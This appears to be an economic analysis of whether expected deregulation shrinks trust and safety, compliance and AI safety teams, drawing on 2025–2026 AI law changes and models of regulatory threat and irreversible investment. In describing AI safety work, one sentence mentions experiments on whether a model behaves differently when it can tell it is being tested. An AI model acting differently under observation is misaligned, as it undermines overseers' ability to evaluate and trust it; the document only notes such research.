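# Does Expected Deregulation Shrink Corporate Trust and Safety, Compliance and AI Alignment Teams?

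## The teams, the rules and the question

Technology companies employ people to limit the harm their products do and to keep the company within the law. At online platforms, most of these people are content moderators and the engineers who build the moderators' tools. Regulated businesses of every kind have compliance officers. AI companies also employ researchers who try to make models behave as intended and test them for dangerous abilities. These staff cost money and seldom bring in revenue themselves, so critics of the industry suspect that these jobs depend on regulation and that companies will cut them once governments signal looser rules.

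Since 2022, large platforms have cut moderation staff and AI companies have dissolved or rearranged safety teams. Since January 2025, the US federal government has worked against AI regulation, including regulation by the states. These events give reason to suspect that expected deregulation shrinks such teams, but over the same years borrowing became more expensive, one large platform was sold, and software took over part of the moderators' work. Finding out whether expected deregulation caused any of the cuts requires specifying which staff were cut, which rule was involved, and what else was happening at the company.

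### What the teams do, and which of them the law requires

Trust and safety is the work of keeping an online service free of abuse. Moderators review posts that users or software have flagged and decide whether each one stays up. Policy specialists revise the rules, for example when the wording on investment scams misses a new variety. Engineers retrain the software that does the first sorting, and other staff handle appeals and police requests. Many moderators work for contractors and so don't appear in the platform's headcount. No major statute requires a platform to keep a team with this name. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the UK's Online Safety Act impose duties such as handling complaints and assessing risks, but largely let companies decide how many people to assign to them.

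A compliance team makes sure a company meets specific legal duties and proves to regulators that it has done so. The work is mostly paperwork. The team checks planned features against the law, writes impact assessments, updates records of the personal data the company holds, trains sales staff and assembles files for auditors. Some laws do require specific compliance roles. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, and the DSA requires the largest platforms to set up an independent compliance function.

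An AI safety team works on alignment (making models behave as intended), on evaluating dangerous capabilities, or on safeguards. Before a release, its members may spend days trying to get the new model to help make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, then train filters to block whatever worked. Others run slower experiments, for instance on whether a model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Much of the testing follows the company's frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework, but neither law specifies how many researchers they must employ, and much alignment research is not legally required. Some of the work these laws directly create is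 compliance work. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advised companies to check whether the Californian law covers them and to start building "internal governance infrastructure".

A change in the law could therefore hurt the three teams to different degrees. If the EU stopped requiring data protection officers, the legal reason for that specific job would disappear. If California repealed its AI law, a developer could stop publishing its framework, but the repeal alone would give it no particular reason to dismiss an alignment researcher, since no statute required it to hire one. Figures that combine the teams don't show this difference. The boundaries between the teams are also unclear, since a trust and safety analyst at one platform may write the risk assessment that a lawyer writes at another.

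### The rule, the expectation and the uncertainty

Accounts of deregulation often conflate the rule in force, the rule a firm expects, and how unsure the firm is of that expectation, though each can change without the others.

Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that a large developer must write, follow and publish a framework, and that the state's Attorney General can enforce civil penalties against one that does not. SB 53 did not change during 2026, so if a developer's safety team shrank that year, a change in the law cannot be the reason.

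The postponement of parts of the EU's AI Act is a clear example of a rule change that firms expected before it was law. The Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that the postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. For eight months the statute gave one date while companies had good reason to plan for a later one. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* noted that the Parliament and the Council still had to ratify the compromise text after negotiators had settled it. A manager who stopped recruiting that spring because a delay looked likely would have been acting on expected deregulation, which means a fall in the probability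 or strictness of the rules a firm thinks it will face, whether or not any rule has yet changed.

Regulatory uncertainty is a wide spread in the rules a firm thinks it may face, as distinct from a change in the average. Suppose one firm is sure it will need ten compliance staff next year, and another thinks it is equally likely to need none or twenty. Both expect ten on average, but only the second is uncertain. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act puts AI developers in a position similar to the second firm's. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*, the act will require them to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents from 1 January 2027. But the White House is pressing Congress to override state laws with federal law, known as federal preemption. Cooley's *New York's Frontier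 AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warned that this could affect the RAISE Act.

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, widens the range of possible rules. It would prohibit states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). By 19 November the same office was calling for "floor preemption", which would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The bill might therefore either limit what states can require or set a minimum they can add to, and a developer drawing up its 2027 budget has to allow for both.

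A single event can change both what regulation companies expect and how sure they are of it. White & Case said the European postponement resolved some of the uncertainty about the August deadline, and added that it "does not materially reduce the work required". On 27 July, the near-term rules therefore became both laxer and more predictable. If compliance hiring fell that autumn, the drop alone would not show which change caused it.

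A company may also do safety work and restrain itself in the hope of averting legislation. Economists call the prospect of such legislation a regulatory threat. When the threat fades, the company can lose its reason for employing staff whom no law required. This matters most for AI safety teams, which AI companies built up before any state had a law like SB 53.

### The rules from 2018 to December 2026

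| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR starts to apply across the EU |
| August 2023 | The DSA starts to apply to the first group of very large platforms, and to most other online services in February 2024 |
| 26 October 2023 | The UK's Online Safety Act becomes law; its duties on illegal content start in March 2025 and those on protecting children in July 2025 |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order that makes developers of the most powerful AI models report safety test results to the government |
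| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force, with duties that start in stages |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, starts to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026 |
| 19 November 2025 | The European Commission proposes to delay part of the AI Act and to amend the GDPR |
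| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |
| 27 March 2026 | New York enacts the final version of the RAISE Act |
| 23 July 2026 | Sponsors from both parties introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Act delay enters into force |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties start, first for stand-alone systems and then for AI built into regulated products |

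In Europe, the GDPR, the DSA and the Online Safety Act all apply as of December 2026. Changes to the GDPR are still a proposal. The member states' governments agreed on a joint position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament must also agree to a final text.

It is debatable how far the AI Act delay counts as deregulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date, attributes the delay partly to the European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act overregulates, but in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and a way for Brussels to buy time.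 Parts of the amendment also tighten the law. White & Case list a new ban on AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, which has applied since 2 December, and wider supervision by the Commission of AI built into very large platforms. But companies no longer have to *ensure* that their staff understand AI well enough, only take measures to support it, which slightly reduces the work of whoever runs the training. A firm that reads the package as Raposo does would keep hiring for 2027, perhaps more slowly.

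The United States still has no federal statute that overrides state AI laws. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) recounts that Congress twice failed to pass one in 2025, first in a budget bill and then in the annual defence bill. The December order followed, setting up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband money. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* (2026) describes how the order also told the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of such laws and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would supersede them. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.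 The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that Broadband Breakfast profiled, replies that neither a president nor an agency has the power to displace them.

SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the RAISE Act is on course to take effect in January. In Colorado, though, the pressure may have worked. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement built around notices to consumers. The privacy group complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". A company that had held back hiring because it expected Colorado to loosen its rules would have been right about the rules.

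The outlook has since shifted the other way. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January after the November midterm elections. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, link that result to a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days that followed, though the fall may have had other causes. Still, expectations about American AI rules clearly differed between March and December 2026, even though SB 53 had not changed, so a headcount dated only by year is of limited use.

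### Other reasons a team might shrink

Safety teams can lose people for reasons unconnected with regulation. Seven recur, and each should leave traces of its own.

| Explanation | What else should be visible |
|---|---|
| Company-wide cost cutting | Sales, recruitment and engineering shrink at about the same rate |
| A new owner | Cuts follow within weeks of the takeover, whatever regulators are doing |
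| Automation | Software makes more of the decisions, and their number holds up as staff leave |
| Outsourcing | Spending on contractors rises as the payroll falls |
| Reorganisation | The same people turn up in other departments doing similar work |
| Competition | Cuts follow rivals' launches, and staff and computing power move to product work |
| Political hostility to moderation | Teams on misinformation and hate speech lose people while those on fraud and child abuse keep theirs |

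Political hostility is the hardest of these to separate from expected deregulation, because one election can bring in a government that both dislikes content moderation and promises lighter rules. A company that wants that government's favour has a motive to make cuts even if it expects the law to stay the same. Competition is also hard to separate, because a firm racing its rivals may have wanted for years to move people off safety work and been held back only by the prospect of regulation.

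Three kinds of evidence help to distinguish between the explanations. The simplest is timing, because a company cannot cut a team in response to an expectation that nobody yet held. Timing is most useful around a dated public surprise, such as the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025, and less useful around elections, which companies try to predict months ahead. Budgets are mostly annual, so a real response may take most of a year to show.

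The second is the safety share, the proportion of all staff who work in safety. Suppose a company of 1,000 people, 100 of them in safety, lays off 300. If 30 of those come from safety, 70 remain out of 700 and the share is still 10%, as expected from general cost cutting. If 60 come from safety, 40 remain and the share drops to 5.7%, which means the company cut safety disproportionately. The share doesn't show why, since automation, outsourcing and reorganisation also lower it. It can also fall without any dismissals at a fast-growing company. If the safety team grows from 100 to 150 while the whole company grows from 1,000 to 3,000, the share halves to 5%.

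Comparing the same firm under different rules is the strongest of the three methods. Suppose a platform cuts the staff who handle American content by 30% and those who handle European content by 10%, in a period when only American rules look likely to loosen. A new owner or a company-wide savings drive would tend to affect both groups, so subtracting one figure from the other removes much of their effect and leaves 20 percentage points to explain. The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of political hostility if that too is mainly American. The method also works only for staff whose work belongs to one jurisdiction. Moderators can sometimes be divided by language or country, but AI safety researchers mostly cannot, because a company usually tests a model once and then sells it everywhere. For them, the evidence has to come mostly from timing and the safety share.

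## What economic theory predicts when rules become less likely or less certain

A company that keeps safety staff in case of a new rule takes on the definite cost of their salaries to avoid a possible loss. Economists have built several models of choices like this, mostly with factories and pollution in mind. Their predictions differ when a rule becomes less likely, and in one model firms can respond by doing more.

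### The expected penalty

In the simplest model, a company keeps a team if the team costs less than the expected loss from not having one. Suppose the team costs $10 million a year, and the company would lose $60 million in fines, postponed product launches and hastily hired consultants if a binding rule took effect while it had no team. If the probability of the rule is 40%, the expected loss is $24 million and the company keeps the team. If the probability falls to 10%, the expected loss falls to $6 million and the company expects to save money by cutting the team. Cutting the team becomes the less expensive choice once the probability falls below one in six.

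Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in the 1960s. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine *Regulation*, the economist Thomas Lyon described the same idea as the conventional view of environmental policy: firms avoid costly clean-up whenever they can, so governments must set penalties high enough to make them comply. According to the review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), staff inside technology companies often make a similar argument to win budgets, citing regulatory risk, including the risk from future rules.

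In this model, expected deregulation does shrink teams, but abruptly. A fall in p from 0.9 to 0.2 changes nothing, but a further fall to 0.15 closes the team. A real company would probably cut in stages, since some jobs protect it from larger losses than others. Regulatory uncertainty has no effect in the model. If the company thinks L is equally likely to be 20 or 100, instead of certain to be 60, the expected loss at p = 0.4 is still 24 and the decision is the same.

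Hiring and firing are also symmetric in this model, so a company with no team would recruit one at the same probability of regulation at which another company would keep its own. That is doubtful because specialists can be hard to find at short notice.

### The value of waiting

A company can't recover what it spent on recruiting and training a team if it later disbands that team. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, treats new workers as a partly irreversible investment because hiring, training and firing all cost money. When a firm can postpone a decision but can't undo it, waiting for new information has value, so the usual rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs is wrong.

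Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory today yields an expected net gain of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields $386 in today's money, so a firm that builds now gives up $86 even though the factory looks profitable. The firm should wait whenever the factory costs more than $642, even though its expected output is worth $1,100. McDonald and Siegel had reached a similar result in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), finding that under reasonable assumptions it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. More uncertainty makes waiting more valuable and so slows investment now, as Bernanke had argued in *Irreversibility,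 Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980).

The same logic applies to staff. Suppose that building a team now costs 25, building it in a rush after the rule passes costs 40, and keeping an existing team for the year costs 10. A company without a team compares 25 today with an expected 40 × p later, and builds if p exceeds 0.625. A company that already has a team compares 10 with 40 × p, and keeps it if p exceeds 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.625, companies neither build teams nor cut them. At p = 0.4, two companies with the same beliefs and costs will behave differently because one of them already has the staff. Both would have a team if they were sure the rule would pass, and neither would if they were sure it wouldn't. Uncertainty about the rule, combined with the cost of recruiting, stops both hiring and firing.

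*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) derives a similar pair of thresholds for firms entering and leaving a market. The thresholds help explain why firms wait for prices well above cost before they invest, then stay in business through long periods of losses, a pattern described in *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992). Hysteresis means that an effect outlasts its cause, and for safety staff it works in both directions. A company that built a team when p was 0.7 keeps it when p falls to 0.4. But if p falls to 0.2 and the company cuts the team, it will not rebuild the team when p recovers to 0.5. A firm that dismissed compliance staff early in 2026 because it expected federal preemption therefore might not rehire after the November midterms, even if it then thought preemption unlikely.

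So far only the average has mattered, but a wider spread also matters when the company expects to learn something soon. If a company with a team puts p at 0.2 and expects no news, it cuts the team, because cutting has an expected cost of 40 × 0.2 = 8 and keeping the team for the year costs 10. But if a vote in three months will move p to either 0 or 0.4 with equal probability, the average is still 0.2, and the company can pay 2.5 to keep the team until the vote and then decide. If p goes to 0, it closes the team and pays nothing more. If p goes to 0.4, it pays another 7.5 to keep the team for the rest of the year. The average cost of waiting is 6.25, which is less than 8, so the company keeps the team at least until the vote.

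Hiring slows for the same reason. At p = 0.7, a company without a team would build one immediately, because building costs 25 and going without has an expected cost of 28. But if a vote in three months is equally likely to move p to 0.4 or to 1, and the rule cannot take effect before then, the company does better to wait. It will build at a cost of 25 if p rises to 1 and go without a team at an expected cost of 16 if p falls to 0.4, for an average of 20.5.

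A freeze of this kind still shrinks a team, because replacing someone who leaves is a hiring decision. A team of 40 that loses a tenth of its members each year and replaces none of them has about 32 people after two years, without any dismissals.

The gap between the thresholds depends on how easily a company can reverse its choice. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, which Dixit and Pindyck wrote with two colleagues, shows that the option to disinvest later generally raises the incentive to invest now. A platform that can end a moderation contract at a month's notice risks little by signing it, so the number of contracted moderators should follow p closely. Alignment researchers are harder to replace, so their numbers should respond more slowly. Pindyck points out that irreversibility has less influence on firms that cannot easily delay, and a company facing a fixed legal deadline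 a few months away is in that position.

### Restraint as a way to avert a law

In both of these calculations, the company cannot change the probability of the rule. Companies threatened with regulation, however, restrain themselves to make the rule less likely.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this as a three-stage game. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and then decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter rule. If they do, the firms lobby back, and the strength of the rule depends on the pressure from each side. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods. Because organising and lobbying take time and money, consumers will accept a smaller cut in pollution if they can get it without lobbying. The firms can therefore cut pollution just enough that lobbying is not worthwhile for consumers,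 and this can cost the firms less than the law would have.

How much firms do voluntarily depends on how hard it is for consumers to organise. If organising is very hard, firms face no real threat and do nothing. As it gets easier, they have to do more. But if it becomes very easy, satisfying consumers may cost firms more than fighting them, and voluntary effort can drop to zero. Maxwell and colleagues warn that public funding for campaign groups could leave both consumers and firms worse off.

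Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, analyse a more direct bargain, in which a regulator and a firm negotiate a voluntary agreement while legislation remains possible. If a law would cost the firm 20 and has a 50% chance of passing, the firm will accept any agreement that costs it less than 10. If the chance falls to 20%, that limit falls to 4. With a single firm, they find that there is always some agreement that benefits both sides, and that a greater chance of legislation generally leads to more abatement. In their model, voluntary effort falls gradually as deregulation becomes more likely, whereas in the expected-penalty model it drops all at once.

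When several firms face the same threat of regulation, each would like the others to do the work of avoiding it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that must both pay an emissions tax unless the industry as a whole meets a target.

| | Firm B takes part | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes part** | A earns 96, B earns 96 | A earns 84, B earns 100 |
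| **Firm A does not** | A earns 100, B earns 84 | Each earns 64 after the tax |

If B takes part, A does better to stay out. If B stays out, A does better to make the whole reduction alone, because 84 is more than 64. So one firm makes the whole reduction and the other pays nothing. This assumes that the tax is certain if the firms miss the target. If the chance of a tax were only 40%, a firm that did nothing would expect about 86, which is more than 84, so neither firm would make the reduction. Similarly, if the threat of regulation weakened, the one AI company that had been doing most of the work might make a large cut, while its rivals had nothing to cut.

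These models were designed for industrial pollution. Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary abatement is binding, for example because the firm has built it into its machinery, but a company can dismiss a safety team once legislators have moved on. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) is closer to that case. In its model, no court can enforce the firm's promise, and the only punishment for breaking it is a later law. The firm keeps its promise only if doing so costs less than the future law, including the cost of lobbying over it, after a discount for delay. Suppose the promise costs 10 and the law would cost 15. If the firm values next period's money at 80% of today's, the law's discounted cost is 12 and the firm keeps its promise. At 60%, the discounted cost is 9 and the firm breaks it. Such a firm may still sign, just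 to delay the law.

### Uncertainty about the threat

Economists usually think voluntary schemes need a strong threat of regulation behind them, and Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who hold this view. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, show that a weaker threat can lead to either less restraint or more.

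In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an industry first chooses how much to do voluntarily and cannot reverse that choice. A campaign group then decides whether to pay for a campaign. If it does, the regulator proposes a law, which passes with a known probability. Suppose the law is worth 100 to the group and would cost the industry 100, and a campaign costs 10. The group won't campaign if the value of what it could still win, multiplied by the probability that the law passes, is no more than 10. If that probability is 50%, the industry must do 80% of what the law would require to prevent a campaign, which leaves the group 20 to win. The industry's cost rises with the square of how much it does, so doing 80% costs 64. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 100 multiplied by the probability that the law passes, as in the expected-penalty model. With these figures, Lyon and Maxwell's formulas give the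 following results.

| Chance that a proposed law passes | Restraint needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that restraint | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0 | 0 | Do nothing, since nobody will campaign |
| 15% | 33% | 11 | 15 | Restrain itself |
| 50% | 80% | 64 | 50 | Do nothing and risk the law |
| 90% | 89% | 79 | 90 | Restrain itself |

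If the chance of passage falls from 90% to 50%, the industry gives up its restraint entirely. If it falls again, to 15%, some restraint returns because preventing a campaign now costs so little. The middle range, in which the industry does nothing, exists only when a campaign costs the group fairly little. It shrinks and eventually disappears as that cost rises. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that as an issue matures and a law becomes more likely, there might be an early burst of voluntary action, then a quiet period, then a second burst.

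They also examine the industry's uncertainty about how much a campaign would cost the group. The cost can be low, medium or high, and they widen the spread without changing the average. In their simulations, a proposed law has a 90% chance of passing and would require an effort of 0.5. When the average campaign cost is 0.17, more uncertainty raises voluntary effort from 0.32 to 0.37, because the industry now has about a one-in-three chance of facing a group that can campaign at low cost and finds it worthwhile to satisfy even that group. When the average cost is 0.05, the same increase in uncertainty lowers effort from 0.45 to 0.39. A low-cost campaign then costs the group nothing, so the industry could prevent it only by doing everything the law would require. Instead, it does just enough to deter a group with high costs.

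Lyon and Maxwell show that the industry will do enough to deter every possible group when e/K < r(1 − a)/2, where K is the average campaign cost, e is the distance from the average to the high or low cost, r is the chance that a proposed law passes, and a is the probability that the campaign cost is average. This condition is easier to meet when the possible costs are close together, the law is likely to pass and the industry is very unsure of the true cost. In the simulation where effort rose, the condition is barely met, with 0.29 on the left side and 0.30 on the right.

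Most of this is hard to apply to a particular AI company. Nobody has measured what it costs a campaign group to get an AI bill proposed, and the model assumes that the industry acts as a single body, which AI companies don't. Still, the model gives a reason not to assume that a weaker threat of regulation must mean less voluntary safety work.

### When the rule is certain

The models' predictions differ most when a rule becomes certain. In the expected-penalty model, the expected loss is 60 when p = 1, and the company keeps its team. In the model with recruiting costs, a company without a team stops waiting and builds one. But a company that restrained itself only to avert the law no longer has that reason once the law passes. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) point out in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* that a regulator who legislates before negotiating removes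 the firm's incentive to enter an agreement.

A threat of this kind has to be conditional. Segerson and Wu (2006) study a tax on water pollution that polluters face only if they fail to meet a target voluntarily, and find that a well-designed threat can be enough to meet the target without anyone paying the tax. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that a government sometimes does best to regulate with some probability but not with certainty. This is consistent with the last row of Lyon and Maxwell's example, where a law with a 90% chance of passing still produces restraint. The 90% applies only once someone proposes the law, and the industry can still prevent the proposal.

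California's SB 53 could strengthen the case for funding some safety staff and weaken it for others. The case is stronger for the people who write and apply the framework the law requires. It is weaker for researchers whose work goes beyond the law and whose managers funded it partly to prevent such a law, unless the company now fears a stricter one. A federal ban on state AI laws would also weaken the case for funding these researchers, because there would be no state laws left for voluntary restraint to prevent. Floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum, would not have this effect because states could still add requirements.

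Cause and effect can also run the other way. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the more a firm does voluntarily, the less likely a law becomes, because the regulator puts less effort into passing it. Large safety teams might then exist where regulation looks unlikely, and a comparison across companies or countries could wrongly suggest that the threat of regulation had never mattered.

Some firms want the rule. Lyon's article in *Regulation* describes how DuPont, the leading maker of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, offered after new evidence in 1988 to stop making them by 1999. Two years later governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out. DuPont gained the most from the change because it was ahead of its rivals in developing substitutes. An AI company with a large safety team could similarly favour a law that obliges competitors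 to build one. Such a company keeps its team partly to show legislators that the work is affordable, and the team remains useful for this purpose until the company gives up on the law.

### What the models leave out

All of these models leave out reasons for having a safety team that do not depend on a new rule. Fleckinger and Glachant list some that other economists have studied, such as attracting consumers and investors or motivating workers, but exclude them by measuring only effort beyond what is already profitable for the firm. The expected-penalty model can include such reasons by adding a term, S, for the team's value without a new rule. The company then keeps the team if p × L + S is more than 10. With L = 60 and S = 5, the fall in p from 0.4 to 0.1 no longer leads to a cut, because 0.1 × 60 + 5 = 11, which is still above 10.

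Concern for reputation can lead companies to invest in AI safety even without legal liability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agencies lose reputation or pay penalties, so they will pay more for a safer model. This gives the supplier a reason to invest in safety even if it is not liable, though it may invest too little because it captures only part of the benefit. Competition generally makes the agencies invest more than would be best for the industry's profits. The paper does not cover catastrophic risks. A travel agency has little reason to pay extra for tests of whether a language model can help make a biological weapon, so reputation probably does more to protect the jobs of staff who reduce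 everyday errors than the jobs of those who evaluate dangerous capabilities.

Economists also disagree about how a mandatory minimum affects this kind of investment. Tsoy finds that a minimum increases investment. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer and colleagues find that a weak minimum can reduce it, in which case repealing a weak rule could help. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs and their omission of competition between the businesses that buy the model.

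Liability under existing law also belongs in S. A company that injures someone may have to pay damages even if no legislature passes an AI statute, and expected deregulation leaves that risk in place unless the new law also blocks such claims. Lyon and Maxwell exclude motives like this to isolate the effect of the regulatory threat. Founders who want safety for its own sake also add to S, and if they value the team at more than it costs, no change in p will affect the team. Outsiders can't observe S. A company that keeps its team when regulation becomes unlikely may have committed founders, or it may just be waiting for news.

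The models also omit staff who quit, which is a more serious gap. In the example with recruiting costs, a company that pays 10 is certain to have a team at the end of the year. If the team has an even chance of leaving anyway, the 10 buys only half as much protection, and the company keeps the team only if p exceeds 0.5 rather than 0.25. Researchers who hear that their managers expect lighter rules may start looking for other jobs. That makes the team less worth paying for, which could prompt more researchers to leave. None of the models includes researchers who resign because they object to how a company treats safety. Because of such resignations, a company that cuts one group could lose members of another that it meant to keep.

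### Predictions for each kind of team

Nobody knows a real company's thresholds, so the models predict the order and direction of changes better than their size. The table assumes that permanent staff are costly to replace and that contractors are not.

| Staff | If a rule becomes less likely | If the spread widens around the same average |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff preparing for a future rule | Hiring stops first, and dismissals follow only if the probability falls much further | The company delays both hiring and dismissals, and the team shrinks as people leave |
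| Compliance staff for a rule in force | Little change while the company can still be fined; hiring slows if repeal looks likely | Few dismissals, with temporary staff for new work |
| Trust and safety employees | The company cuts work done mainly for regulators and keeps work that users and advertisers value | A hiring freeze for the work done for regulators |
| Contracted moderators | Numbers fall quickly, and recover quickly if the rule becomes likely again | Little change |
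| AI safety staff whose work helps to avert a law | Usually fewer in Segerson and Miceli's model; fewer or more in Lyon and Maxwell's | Fewer or more, depending on what a campaign costs and how likely a law is to pass |
| AI safety staff whose work customers, courts or founders value | Little direct change, though some may leave if colleagues lose their jobs | Little change |

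## Measured effects of new, repealed and threatened rules in other industries

Economists have measured how American firms responded when governments tightened, loosened or proposed rules on oil drilling, banking, accounting and toxic waste. Researchers have measured compliance labour under rules that took effect, so those results apply most directly to compliance teams, but for rules that were only threatened they have mostly measured pollution, which is a weaker guide to staffing.

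### The Regulation Index

Companies rarely publish what they spend on compliance staff. *Measuring Regulation* (Simkovic and Zhang, 2019), a conference draft, estimates it from official job statistics for more than 270 industries. The US Department of Labor keeps a database that lists the tasks in each occupation, 22 on average, and rates the importance of each task. Simkovic and Zhang searched 19,612 task descriptions for words such as "compliance", "safety" and "statute", threw out false matches such as computer "codes", and kept 833. They then calculated how much of each occupation consists of these tasks. They counted shares of a fifth or less as zero, which left 20 occupations, mostly lawyers, compliance officers and similar jobs. Finally, they combined these shares with what each industry pays each occupation to produce the Regulation Index, the percentage of an industry's labour costs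 that pays for regulation-related tasks.

They illustrate the index with an industry of two workers. One earns $20 an hour and does no regulation-related work. The other earns $40 an hour and has two tasks, one of which is related to regulation. That task is a third as important as the other, so it makes up a quarter of the job, or $10 of the hourly pay. The industry pays $60 an hour in total, so its index is 10/60, or about 17%. Real values are far lower. Across private industry the index rose from 0.19% in 2002 to 0.30% in 2016, and in heavily regulated industries such as finance and energy it ranged from 0.86% to 3.21%.

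The usual alternative is to count restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations. That method measures deregulation poorly because a law that grants exemptions can make the rulebook longer. After Congress loosened the rules for oil and gas in 2005, the count for that industry went up.

Simkovic and Zhang checked the index against three large rule changes. For each one, they picked comparison industries that buy a lot from the affected industry and whose index had been moving in parallel with that industry's index.

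| Change in the rules | Spending on regulation-related labour in the affected industry | Comparison industries |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Policy Act of 2005 | Oil and gas extraction: down $56 million from 2005 to 2008 | Refining, gas distribution and basic chemicals: up $40 million |
| Stricter offshore rules after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 | Oil and gas extraction: up $212 million from 2010 to 2014 | The same three industries: down $11.5 million |
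| Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis | Finance: up $2.2 billion a year from 2011 to 2016, or 0.19% of payroll | Real estate: up $0.16 billion a year, or 0.03% of payroll |

The Energy Policy Act is the only deregulation of the three. It exempted oil and gas extraction from parts of two federal water laws and removed most hydraulic fracturing from Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversight. It also preempted some state and local rules. Oil prices rose for most of the next three years, so general cost cutting is unlikely to explain the fall in compliance spending. This is good evidence that firms spend less on compliance staff once the law requires less.

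New rules probably didn't cause all of the $212 million rise, so comparing it with the $56 million fall doesn't show that firms hire compliance staff more readily than they let them go. The spill killed 11 workers and was the largest at sea up to that time. Drillers facing lawsuits and nervous insurers would probably have hired some lawyers and safety engineers without any new rule. American oil and gas production was also booming by 2014, and growing industries hire more staff of all kinds.

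The financial crisis similarly complicates the figures for Dodd-Frank, but differences within finance help separate the Act's effect from that of the crisis. The index rose most for lenders, followed by exchanges, and both faced substantial new duties under the Act. It rose less for insurers, which went through the same crisis but got few new duties.

The best comparison is between firms in the same industry. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, tightened financial reporting mainly for publicly traded companies. Simkovic and Zhang followed workplaces that the government had surveyed once before and once after the Act, and compared those of public firms with those of private firms of similar size in the same industry. Public firms increased the share of payroll spent on regulation-related work by an extra 0.022 percentage points, about 8%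 of the 0.28% that the average workplace had been spending. In the states where the public firms had their headquarters, the increase was 0.061 points.

Nearly all of this increase came from large public firms. Small firms, which regulators repeatedly exempted or gave more time, showed no detectable increase. Small firms also had shareholders to reassure after Enron, so the law seems to explain the large firms' hiring better than investor pressure does. The small firms may also be an early example of how postponing a deadline affects recruitment, though some of them just had less to do.

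### Why the published figures blur anticipation

All of these are responses to actual rule changes. To find out whether firms act on an expected change, a researcher would need to track staffing between the first serious talk of a new law and its passage. The published job statistics are too coarse for that, because the government surveys about 1.2 million workplaces over three years and publishes the average of the three.

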